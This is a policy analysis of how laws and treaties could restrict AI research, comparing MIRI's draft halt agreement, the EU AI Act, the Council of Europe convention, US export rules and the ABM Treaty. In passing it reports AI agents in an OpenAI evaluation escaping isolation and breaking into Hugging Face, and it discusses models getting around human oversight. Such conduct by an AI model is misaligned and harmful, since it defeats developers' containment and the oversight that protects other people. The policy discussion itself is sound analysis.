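The upper limit is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about three times as much computing power as the limit allows, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The limit is a tenth of the level at which the American bill's pause would begin. Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a margin of safety in case better methods made smaller runs dangerous.

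The proposed limit is stricter for existing models because developers have published the parameters of many of them for anyone to download. A treaty could hardly stop people from using those models, but it could stop them from making large changes to them. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as further training.

Before starting a training run in the monitored band, a developer would have to submit all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the computing power the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on a list kept by the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency, which could also demand saved copies of the model and order a pause. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It, is more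 lenient and normally counts 30 days without a response from the agency as approval.

Nobody would need permission for a run below 10^22 FLOP. A cluster of sixteen H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, could perform that many operations in about a week. The chips together cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory might have. Reaching 10^24 FLOP on the same cluster would take two years. The agreement would require any larger cluster to be in a monitored facility, so an illegal run that avoided inspectors would be very slow.

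The agency could make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology, and could allow training runs above the upper limit under its supervision. Ordinary prototype testing is not a training run, so it would not need an exception.

A numerical limit avoids many arguments but not all of them. Miotti counted operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues convert to 16-bit operations or count the total performed, whichever is higher. The two treaties' limits of 10^24 are therefore not quite the same. MIRI's training articles also do not say whether successive runs on one model count as a single run. If each run counts separately, a developer could do a lot of training through a series of small runs. The drafters could fix this gap by adding a sentence, whereas a vague word like "development" is harder to fix.

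The larger weakness is that the training limits do not restrict models that already exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained a system that is dangerous to run, governments have to control its use as well as further training. If the agreement took effect tomorrow, the training limits would not stop OpenAI from rerunning the agents from its July evaluation.

### The presumption about a developer's aim

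Under the presumption in Article II, a company that trained a model with ten times the permitted computing power would count as aiming at superintelligence, even if it insisted that it was only trying to design better medicines. The agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

That assumption has serious consequences between governments because Article XII allows states to take "Protective Actions" against anyone working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement. States would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council first, but as a last resort they could sabotage a project with cyberattacks or destroy its hardware by military force. A state would need evidence of an oversized training run, but not of its purpose, to act against it. The accused state would have five days to explain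 itself under the dispute procedure, but the definition contains no way to rebut the presumption.

The presumption applies only to the limits on training. A laboratory that did forbidden research on a few small computers would break the agreement, but other states would need separate evidence that it was aiming at superintelligence. This distinction seems sensible because a training run above 10^24 FLOP takes hundreds of advanced chips several weeks, so nobody is likely to start one by accident. A researcher, however, can find a better training method while looking for something else, and the agreement provides for reporting such "inadvertent discoveries".

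### Why a fixed cap would not last

Scher and his co-authors call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they included it because developers can make models more capable with better algorithms as well as more computing power. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) warns that if a treaty banned only one of these, progress would continue through the other, often in ways that are hard to predict.

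Suppose, for example, that a dangerous system would take 10^27 FLOP to train today, and that better methods halve this requirement every year. (The starting figure is invented, because nobody knows the real one.) A cap of 10^24 FLOP is a thousand times lower than the starting figure, but ten halvings would reduce the requirement by a factor of 1,024. So after ten years someone could train the system without exceeding the cap.

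Halving is a cautious assumption. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the system would come under the cap in a little over six years.

| Years after the cap begins | FLOP needed if the requirement halves each year | FLOP needed if it falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
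| 3 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 7 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| 11 | 4.9 × 10^23 | 5.6 × 10^21 |

At the faster rate, the dangerous training run would fall below MIRI's monitoring threshold by the eleventh year. Anyone with sixteen good chips could then train the system in a few days without breaking the training limits or telling the authorities.

Miotti would keep lowering the cap. That works for a while, but the rule gradually reaches smaller computers. If regulators halved a limit of 10^24 every year, it would fall to 10^22 in less than seven years and forbid work that a university laboratory could do in a week. If they had to cut it to a third each year, it would take a little over four years. Scher and colleagues think consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, but they doubt anyone could monitor those computers and consider it wrong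 to try.

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 7.2, according to an estimate cited by the MIRI team. In the halving example, one discovery of that size would immediately shorten the cap's useful life by nearly three years, and an annual conference might not meet until months later. The team also worries that an approach other than deep learning, today's dominant method, might succeed with so little computing power that the cap would hardly matter.

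The yearly estimate describes a period in which companies could test ideas at any scale they could afford. A cap might by itself slow progress. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that many ideas do well in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones, and that some of the most important discoveries help by different amounts at different scales. A researcher who could not run large experiments would find it harder to tell which ideas were worth keeping.

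But the same paper cites a study that found about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had required less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half of what MIRI's agreement would let anyone own without monitoring. So a cap would probably slow the search for better algorithms but not stop it. If AI systems took over much of the research, the search might even speed up.

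Whether a treaty needs to restrict research therefore depends partly on how long the halt is meant to last. If governments wanted five years to write safety rules, a low compute cap with regular reviews might be enough without restrictions on research. MIRI wants a halt that can last for decades, and a fixed cap is unlikely to stay effective for that long if research on better algorithms is unrestricted.

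### The five categories of restricted research

MIRI's researchers have published two versions of the list. The draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts research in five categories under Article VIII:

- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would make models more capable or make "AI development, deployment, or use" more efficient
- ways to train a model on computers spread over many places, or on widely available consumer hardware
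- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Much of this list is meant to protect the other rules. Inspectors can find a large cluster of chips, but they would struggle to find a training run spread over thousands of home computers. A new way to make chips could create a supply that nobody tracks, and a data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide. An approach outside machine learning might need too little computing power for the training limits to apply.

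The November version has four categories. It drops the one for other approaches to AI, though Scher and colleagues say states could later add some of these approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. It also narrows the category for training methods. As MIRI summarises it, this category would cover only research that concerns general-purpose AI and would either "significantly increase" a model's abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed to get there. The agreement expressly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

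#### Controlled and banned research

Work on a listed topic may still be allowed. Under the book's draft, a Research Controls division inside the new international agency would decide which activities are "controlled" and which are "banned", and would review the controlled ones. Governments could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise support banned research. The November version keeps the Research Controls division but replaces "banned" with "prohibited".

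The ban on teaching and publishing matters a great deal to universities, because a professor who never trains a model could still put her government in breach by explaining a banned method to a class.

The draft does not assign the five categories, or parts of them, to the classes. It lists chip design as a restricted topic, for example, but does not specify whether a chip designer would have to file reports or stop that work. Until the division decided, the list would identify only possible prohibitions.

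#### Who may change the list

The Research Controls division would answer researchers' questions about the boundaries of restricted research and could propose changes to them. In an emergency, the agency's director-general could change the boundaries immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

In the book's draft, the council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. It tries to reach consensus on a change, but after 24 hours it can decide by majority vote. In the November version, the council starts with only the United States and China, and either can veto a change.

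A flexible list makes sense in a field where one discovery can undo years of planning. But it also makes the law less predictable, and predictability was the main reason to have a list. Work might be lawful one day and banned the next, and a country that wanted to punish violations would have to decide whether an international official could change its criminal law overnight. The veto in the November version makes permanent changes harder, including relaxing a restriction that has turned out to be pointless.

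### How broad a list can be

The advantage of a list over a general ban on R&D depends on how the list describes its topics. "More efficient AI chips" is fairly clear, but "improvements to the methods used to create frontier models" is not, because the book's draft defines those methods to include network designs, training algorithms and the ways developers select or generate data.

On a natural reading, the restrictions cover research by people who are not trying to build a superintelligence. A student who has never trained a large model might find a better way to remove duplicate pages from a collection of web text. Her work would be restricted because data selection is one of the listed methods, and cleaner data makes training more efficient. The restrictions would also cover a company that improves distillation, in which engineers train a small model to imitate a large one, so that a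 hospital can run the small model on its own computers. The improvement makes AI cheaper to use.

The words "deployment, or use" extend the category well past what most people mean by development. Unlike the American export definition, which stops at serial production, MIRI's category has no end point, and it can include a method that only makes finished models cheaper to run. Annotations to the book's draft suggest a reason for the broad wording. They mention AlphaGo, a 2016 system for playing the board game Go, which does not fit neatly into today's stages of pretraining, post-training and use, so a list built around those stages might miss the next important method.

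An experiment's small size does not exempt it either. The training limits don't restrict a training run below 10^22 FLOP, but the run may still be restricted research if its purpose is to test a better training algorithm. So the student with a small cluster has to consider her purpose as well as her computing power, even though a numerical limit was supposed to make purpose irrelevant.

Drafts of the agreement are also unclear about methods that improve a model's answers without training it further. The definition in Article II excludes prompting and every other method that leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged. Yet in their commentary Scher and colleagues say the restrictions would need to cover advances in the algorithms for running models as well as training them, which would include a new way to make a finished model reason better.

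The definition of AI itself may be too broad. Its drafters say it needs refinement to exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. Together with the book draft's category for approaches other than machine learning, it could restrict a good deal of ordinary computer science.

The November wording deals with some of this, since neither the student's data cleaning nor the hospital's small model seems likely to "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed for superintelligence. But a researcher may not know how much computing power a method will save until she has tried it, and Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. If a team tests thirty changes to a training method and one is a breakthrough, it is unclear whether the team broke the rules when it began the tests, when it saw the results or only when it continued the work afterwards.

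Even the broader list has some advantages over a bare ban on "research and development". It identifies the topics that worry the drafters, leaves most of science alone and gives researchers an office that has to answer their questions. But an engineer working on language models might find that nearly everything she does is on the list. The MIRI team more or less accepts this. It hopes the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, but says they may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

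### Attempts to draw a better line

The details of Article VIII remain unsettled. In an online discussion of the agreement, one of its authors said the team did not have good answers about what those details should be, and he might spend a couple of months on them. Scher returned to research restrictions in June 2026 to examine how governments could verify them, but treated the choice of which research to restrict as "out of scope".

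A reader who welcomed the agreement offered several possible tests, describing them as bad ideas meant to prompt better ones. One would require every project to declare a specific task, such as driving a car or predicting how proteins interact. Predicting text would be too general to qualify. This test would be easy to explain and fairly easy to check, but it might not have caught the transformer. Researchers at Google introduced that design in 2017 mainly for machine translation, which is a specific task, and others soon found that it worked for a wide range of other tasks.

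Another suggestion was to ban any system that works well when researchers copy it into a different field. This rule would have covered the transformer, but only after its inventors had built it and someone had tried it elsewhere. It would also make the legality of a project depend on what other people later do with it. Under a variation, developers would have to disable parts of a system and show that it stops working without knowledge of its own field. Both tests require experiments with a finished prototype, so they could help an agency decide which systems to allow but would not help a researcher decide whether to begin.

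The same reader proposed judging a project by the reasons its researchers give for finding it promising, and those reasons would have to be specific to one field. This test could work before the research starts. But applicants would learn which reasons to write, and a regulator would again have to assess their intentions.

MIRI's agreement already limits monitored training runs to approved methods, which might achieve some of the aims of research restrictions with less intrusion. A developer could not lawfully use a newly discovered algorithm in a large run until the agency had approved it. A treaty could stop there and leave people free to look for better algorithms. Supporters of research restrictions could reply that secret projects and countries outside the treaty can also use a published method, and that the approved list offers no protection once a dangerous run needs less than 10^22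 FLOP. These objections are strong for a halt of several decades and weaker for a short one.

A committee will have to apply whichever test the drafters choose. The reader who suggested the tests worried that the members would face constant pressure to permit more and could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary when they had not. In the November version, the two governments whose companies have the most to gain from a generous interpretation would make the final decisions.

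## The case for leaving research and pre-release testing outside the law

Nobody would need such a committee if the law left research alone, and the first broad AI laws mostly do. They apply once an AI system reaches people. Before then, researchers can study, build and test it without following the AI rules, though other laws still apply.

The idea of exempting research and pre-release testing comes from product safety law, which mostly applies from the point of sale. Applying the same approach to AI protects research and still lets governments act before a product hurts its users. It assumes that an unreleased system does little harm.

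### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The treaty covers "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Its explanatory report gives examples of these activities, including planning, design, data collection, model building, testing, use and retirement (Council of Europe, 2024). That scope is broader than the definition of "development" in American export rules.

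Under Article 3(3), the convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless people carry out "testing or similar activities" in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Suppose a company is developing a program that ranks job applicants. Testing it on invented CVs is exempt, but the work probably loses the exemption if the company tests the program on real applicants and employers see the rankings. That test could lead to discrimination, and the "potential" to interfere with rights is enough, even if nobody has suffered discrimination and the company has not sold the program.

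The exemption is also temporary for anything that people eventually use. According to the explanatory report, a system that becomes available has to comply in principle with the convention, and this includes the way its developers designed and built it. A company that plans a release therefore has to think about the convention during its research. Exempt work must still follow human rights law, domestic law and recognised ethical standards for science. (The report helps readers understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it.)

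Other articles encourage testing. States must require it, where appropriate, before a system's first use and after significant changes. Article 13 calls on them to enable "controlled environments" in which developers can experiment under official supervision. Article 25 requires governments to exchange information about serious risks, including risks that arise in research, and Article 3(3) expressly preserves that duty. But the convention does not oblige a laboratory doing exempt research to tell its government anything, so the government may not know about the risks it is supposed to share.

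A military laboratory would not need the research exemption, because the convention excludes national defence. States may also leave out work that protects their national security.

#### Drafting changes and current status

A December 2023 draft of the Council of Europe's AI treaty referred to the "design, development, use and decommissioning" of AI systems in a preamble paragraph about future agreements. The final version of that paragraph refers instead to activities within the lifecycle, though the older list survives in a paragraph about digital literacy. The explanatory report says the drafters chose not to specify the activities because these vary with the technology and change over time. This open wording makes the research exemption more important, since "lifecycle" could otherwise include the first sketch of a design.

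The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). As of October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and no other ratifications. Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States have signed but not ratified. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, the treaty still needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

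Each party to the convention may choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has promised to apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine will take unspecified "other appropriate measures". The EU has declared that it will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act. A private laboratory in France or Germany would therefore mainly follow that act, whose research exemptions differ from the convention's.

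### The exemptions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Parts of it already apply, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The EU amended it in July 2026 but left both research exemptions unchanged, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

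Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption covers finished tools as well as unfinished ones, so a university could train a model to predict the shapes of proteins and use it in its own experiments for years without following the act. But research must be the only purpose, so the university would probably lose the exemption if it also sold the model's predictions to drug companies.

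Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. The work can be entirely commercial in purpose. A team could test an unreleased model, analyse the results and change its design without being subject to the act.

Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as temporary testing outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. Developers can run such tests if they follow the act's ordinary requirements or use one of its special procedures. One of these is a regulatory sandbox, in which an authority supervises the work. Tests outside a sandbox require, among other things, free and informed consent from participants.

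#### Examples from the European Commission

The act bans a few practices outright, including AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the research exemptions affect these bans:

- A developer may experiment with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product.
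- Scientists may study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli from an AI system.
- A town that wants to try out face recognition on volunteers in the street during carnival has to comply with the act.

The scientists and the town both test AI on people, but only the scientists are exempt. Article 2(6) applies to them because their sole purpose is research, and that article has no exception for real-world testing. The town is testing a product, so it has to rely on Article 2(8), which does not cover real-world testing. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exemptions mean.

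The AI Act and the convention would also treat some dangerous tests differently, because the act's exemption in Article 2(8) depends on where a test takes place, while the convention's depends on what the test could do to people's rights. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so their escape would not clearly have turned a laboratory evaluation into real-world testing under the act. Under the convention, a regulator could argue that the evaluation had the potential to interfere with other people's rights from the start.

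Researchers and companies still find the boundaries of the AI Act's research exemptions unclear. Stakeholders have asked the European Commission for more detail, according to Interoperable Europe. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* mentions pre-clinical research and product development as unclear areas. Article 2(6) refers to "scientific" research and development, and it is unclear whether a company's product research qualifies.

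#### The 2026 amendments

The July 2026 amendments took the same approach in banning AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system or putting it into service if the system is intended to make the forbidden material, or if it foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards.

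The preamble also protects red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Testers can only learn whether a model will produce child abuse material by trying to make it do so. The ban permits this where national law gives them a defence.

The EU also opened real-world testing to more AI systems. Developers could already test certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, outside a sandbox. The amendments extend this permission to AI in many products that have their own EU safety laws, subject to safeguards. For some other products, such as aircraft, member states may allow real-world tests if they first set detailed rules and notify the European Commission. The new provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026).

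### Fundamental research in American export law

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts the results of fundamental research from American export rules if the researchers intend to publish them. Its section *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines such research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions on the work for commercial or national security reasons.

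Export controls exist to keep know-how from particular foreign countries and people, so requiring a licence to send a method abroad protects nothing once anyone can read it in a journal. But a professor may want to discuss her results with a foreign student months before the paper appears, and she needs to know then whether she may. The rule therefore depends on whether she intends to publish them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, it does not matter whether a journal ever accepts the paper.

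The regulation's test for this intention is whether the researchers are free to publish, which is easier to check than intentions usually are. A company that funds a university project may review the paper to remove confidential information it supplied, or to protect its patent rights if the review causes only a temporary delay. A general right to forbid publication would end the exclusion. Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, tells its staff that they also lose the exclusion if they accept limits on the citizenship of the research team.

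The exclusion covers only what the research produces. A professor who receives controlled technology for a project cannot pass it to a foreign student merely because the professor will publish her own results. If researchers decide to keep their results secret, the results become subject to the regulations, provided they are of a type the regulations cover.

A university and an AI company could therefore run the same experiment and get different legal treatment. The export rules do not cover a new training method that the university intends to publish and is free to publish, but they do cover the same method if the company keeps it as a trade secret. Much of the most advanced AI research happens in companies that do not publish their best methods, so the exclusion protects less of the field than it would have when universities led it.

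### Arguments for leaving research free

One argument is that freedom of science is a right, so governments may regulate what people do with knowledge but should not decide which questions they may ask. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires scientific research to be "free of constraint", and the European Commission's guidelines explain the AI Act's exemptions partly by the importance of research to scientific progress.

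Even Scher accepts that the effects of research are hard to predict. An official who can't tell where a line of work will lead can't reliably forbid the dangerous part and allow the rest. Once a product is ready for sale, the official can examine what it does and who will use it.

Another argument is that a ban would sacrifice the benefits of more capable AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called Sanders and Casar's bill a "profound mistake" on the day they announced it (ITIF, 2026). In the same statement, its president, Daniel Castro, said he expects more capable AI to speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. He considers these benefits "already tangible", while "many of the most dire risks remain speculative".

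A ban on superintelligence would leave most of the benefits of today's AI intact, which weakens this comparison. The country would lose the additional benefits of future systems, but those are also a prediction. Castro may still be right that the loss would be very large. The American bill makes his objection more serious, because its broad list of precursor characteristics could outlaw systems that already help scientists.

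Castro also argues that an American ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the risk, because China would continue. This is a strong objection to a national law that other countries do not copy. It does not apply in the same way to MIRI's proposed agreement, which would start with both the United States and China, though such an agreement would need good verification for the same reason.

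Castro wants "safety research, testing, and security work" to continue alongside the development of more capable systems. The European Commission considers early research essential to ensuring that products meet safety and ethical standards before release. The convention requires tests before a system's first use where appropriate, and it would be odd for a government to require such tests and then prosecute the people who run them.

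Even a strict law needs to exempt some testing, though exempting all pre-release work would go much further. Supporters of a ban could correctly answer that nobody would need to test new superintelligent systems if nobody built them, but that doesn't deal with the models that already exist, and officials enforcing a ban would need tests to decide whether a model was forbidden.

### Whether product exemptions suit a ban on creation

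If a legislature copied the exemption in Article 2(8) of the AI Act into a ban on superintelligence, a company could still lawfully design, train and test a superintelligent system. It would break the law only when it marketed the system or put it into service. If the system escaped during a test, the ban would apply too late to prevent the escape.

This is a fault in the copying, not in the AI Act, which was written mostly to address harms that begin when people encounter a product. The new ban on intimate images is an example. A model that could produce such images harms nobody through them unless it produces some. Red-teamers can examine it safely, and its developer can add safeguards before release. But a system that might act against its developers could be dangerous the first time they run it.

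The convention's exemption would be easier to adapt to a ban. A test of a system that could overpower a government would have the potential to interfere with democracy, so the exemption would not apply. But the convention would then require risk management rather than a prohibition. Article 16 requires states to consider a "moratorium or ban" only for certain uses of AI. Design work and the analysis of earlier results would remain exempt because neither is a test or closely resembles one.

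Developers also may not know in advance what a test could do, since they often test a model to discover its abilities. If the exemption disappears whenever a test might be catastrophic, a regulator could withdraw it from nearly all work on advanced models or never withdraw it, depending on how cautious the regulator is. A ban would need a more definite trigger, such as a compute threshold or a specific ability found in earlier tests.

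The American export exclusion would suit a ban on superintelligence even less. It favours research that people intend to publish, because export controls cannot protect information that is already public. Under a ban, however, publishing a cheap way to build a forbidden system would help anyone in the world to build one, so MIRI's draft would prohibit the publication of banned research. A legislature that copied the export exclusion would exempt a laboratory that planned to post the method online but prosecute one that kept it secret.

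However, freedom of science allows some bans on making things. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, a treaty on biology and medicine, protects scientific research but forbids creating human embryos for research. Scientists may still study human reproduction and publish what they find.

The Oviedo Convention's ban on creating human embryos for research works partly because a scientist knows whether she is creating one. An AI developer may not know whether a model is superintelligent until after training and testing it. The Oviedo example supports a narrow ban on a clearly described act that leaves related research legal. It is less useful to a legislature that wants to ban systems based on their abilities.

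### Models that companies use only internally

The existing exemptions can also leave a powerful model outside the rules after its developers have finished testing it. A company might train a model that is very good at hacking or AI research and let only its own staff use it, because it decides that the model is too dangerous to sell or is worth more as a secret tool than as a product.

The AI Act distinguishes AI models, the trained networks, from the AI systems that people build with them. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to a provider that places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A company that lets only its employees use a model has not supplied it to anyone else. The act's preamble confirms that the model duties should not apply to purely internal processes, provided that these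 processes are not essential to a product or service for other people and do not affect anyone's rights.

Incidents at AI laboratories have already made enforcement a practical matter. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* covered a case involving OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies sell models in Europe, which gives regulators some leverage over them, but a company that sold nothing there would be harder to regulate.

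People who want to exempt research can reply that a legislature could close the gap with separate duties for internal use, without banning research. The AI Act already contains part of the solution, because it counts supplying an AI *system* for one's own use in the EU as putting it into service. The European Commission gives the example of a public authority that builds a scoring system to predict fraud by recipients of a household allowance. The authority never sells the system, but the act applies as soon as the authority uses it for that purpose.

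The boundary between exempt development and regulated use is not very clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the act excludes in-house development, yet the European Commission mentions it when explaining what putting a system into service means. One way to reconcile these is to treat the work as development until staff begin using the system for its intended purpose. But engineers who write code every day with an unreleased AI agent and report its mistakes to the training team are using and testing it at the same time.

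Even when the act applies to an internal system, it may require little. Most of its demanding rules concern high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, and designing AI experiments is not obviously one of them. The act may not apply at all to a system used in the United States, unless someone uses its output in the EU. Article 2(6) also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and a company could argue that this includes a system built only to do AI research. If a court agreed, the exemption would protect the internal use that supporters of a ban fear most.

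California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, deals with internal use more directly. The largest developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. They must also send regular summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These duties can apply to a model that the company never releases, and they leave research lawful.

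A law of this kind answers the objection that regulators will not hear about internal models, at least if companies assess them honestly. It does not stop a company from running a model it has itself assessed as dangerous. A legislature could address this, for example by letting an authority order a company to suspend internal use or by requiring a licence for models with particular abilities. Most design, analysis and small-scale testing would remain unrestricted, but the authority would need enough access to the company's computers to know when to intervene.

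## How arms control treaties separated research from development

Arms control negotiators have dealt with the same problem of access since the early 1970s, because no government likes to let foreigners into its weapons laboratories. Several treaties had to define how far a state could go in private before its work became prohibited development. States have sometimes observed these limits for decades, mostly where outsiders could see or measure a violation. Where detecting a violation would have required access to drawings or computer files, the parties either left the work unrestricted or banned it without a reliable way to check compliance.

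### Field testing in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on 26 May 1972 to limit defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Each country relied on its ability to strike back after an attack. If one defended its whole territory, the other would build more missiles to get through. The treaty therefore allowed each side only two small defended areas, with up to 100 interceptor missiles in each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area.

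Article V was stricter about systems that a country could expand quickly. Each side promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile equipment on land. Engineers could still develop and test fixed, land-based systems at agreed ranges. In the analysis it sent to President Nixon with the treaty, the State Department (1972) listed the existing ranges as White Sands in New Mexico, Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan.

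The article does not mention research, so senators wanted to know where development began. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, told them that the ban started with the field testing of a prototype or a "breadboard" model, a rough working version built to try out a design. Design work and laboratory tests were lawful. His reason was that each country would check on the other with what the treaty calls "national technical means", chiefly satellites and radars, and a satellite can photograph a test range but not the inside of a laboratory.

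Smith assured the Senate that both delegations understood the word this way. But the Soviet side had accepted the American interpretation only implicitly, and nobody wrote it into the treaty. The verb in the Russian text means "create" rather than "develop".

Field testing comes late in the work on a new weapon, but setting the limit there still gave plenty of warning. A country with a successful interceptor had to manufacture hundreds more and build large radars to guide them, which took years. The other side would see this and could respond.

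The American negotiators also wanted a definition of testing that did not depend on motives. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) lists their examples of events that would show that a country had tested equipment "in an ABM mode", such as flying an interceptor against a target whose path resembled that of a long-range missile. An observer could recognise such a flight without knowing what the engineers intended. The two sides agreed that, outside certain permitted uses, neither would deploy one powerful type of radar if its average power multiplied by its antenna area exceeded three million watt-square metres.

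### The Soviet attempt to ban research

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a shield that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) began work on one. The State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) described SDI as a research programme that complied fully with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, with "no decision made to proceed beyond research".

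Soviet leaders wanted to stop SDI before it reached that decision. When talks opened in Geneva in March 1985, their negotiators proposed banning the "development (including scientific research)" of space weapons, according to the CIA's *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* (1986). Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko had already admitted that a ban on preparing papers inside a laboratory would be hard to verify.

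The negotiators tried to narrow the ban to allow basic and exploratory research but forbid "purposeful" research, meaning work under military contracts to create a specific weapon. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told Time magazine that the ban would apply to projects that were about to produce prototypes and outdoor tests. He said that satellites could read car licence plates, so they could certainly monitor field tests.

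Negotiators still found it hard to agree on the stage at which the ban should begin. Soviet engineers built a mock-up of a weapon after officials had approved it for full-scale development, while American engineers often built one before anyone had chosen a design. A ban that began with mock-ups would therefore have stopped the Americans at an earlier point in their work. The CIA attributed most of the confusion to Soviet negotiators describing American projects in Soviet terms.

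By mid-1986 the Soviet side had dropped the phrase "scientific research", because the idea of banning science had no political credibility in the West. Its new proposal allowed research up to the construction of mock-ups or test models, inside or outside a laboratory, and offered to open the relevant laboratories to inspectors. The CIA concluded that the new proposal would have stopped the same activities as the old one, and the United States never agreed to it.

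### The reinterpretation of 1985

Meanwhile the Reagan administration wanted more freedom under the existing treaty. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the treaty permitted the development and testing of defences based on "new physical concepts". The next day the arms control adviser Paul Nitze pointed out in a memorandum to McFarlane, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, that Congress and America's allies had until then heard the opposite. A week later George Shultz, the secretary of state, called the new interpretation "fully justified" but said that SDI would keep to the old one.

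Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued for the new interpretation. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters long-range missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer treated that list as part of the definition. On his reading, a laser in space was not an ABM system, so Article V did not forbid developing or testing it. The only rule for lasers was in a side agreement, Agreed Statement D. It required the two governments to discuss and agree on limits if systems based on "other physical principles" appeared, and it did not mention testing.

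Harbour (1989) argues in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* that most of this is wrong. The comma before "currently" makes the list a description of 1972 technology, not a limit on the definition. Her example is "Tom ate the pies, throwing away their crusts". Without the comma, "throwing" would describe the pies instead of Tom. She also points out that Agreed Statement D uses "ABM systems" for systems based on new principles, so the term cannot cover only the old ones.

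The 1972 analysis for Nixon supports Harbour on the definition, because it describes Article II as defining a system "in terms of its function". It offers her less support on testing, since its passage on future technology discusses only whether states could deploy such systems.

Supporters of the new interpretation also had a practical argument. *Weighing the Evidence*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said that important SDI projects needed years of planning, which could begin only if the government adopted the broad interpretation as policy. Another Heritage paper, *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, challenged even Smith's definition by citing testimony that seemed to allow development right up to deployment.

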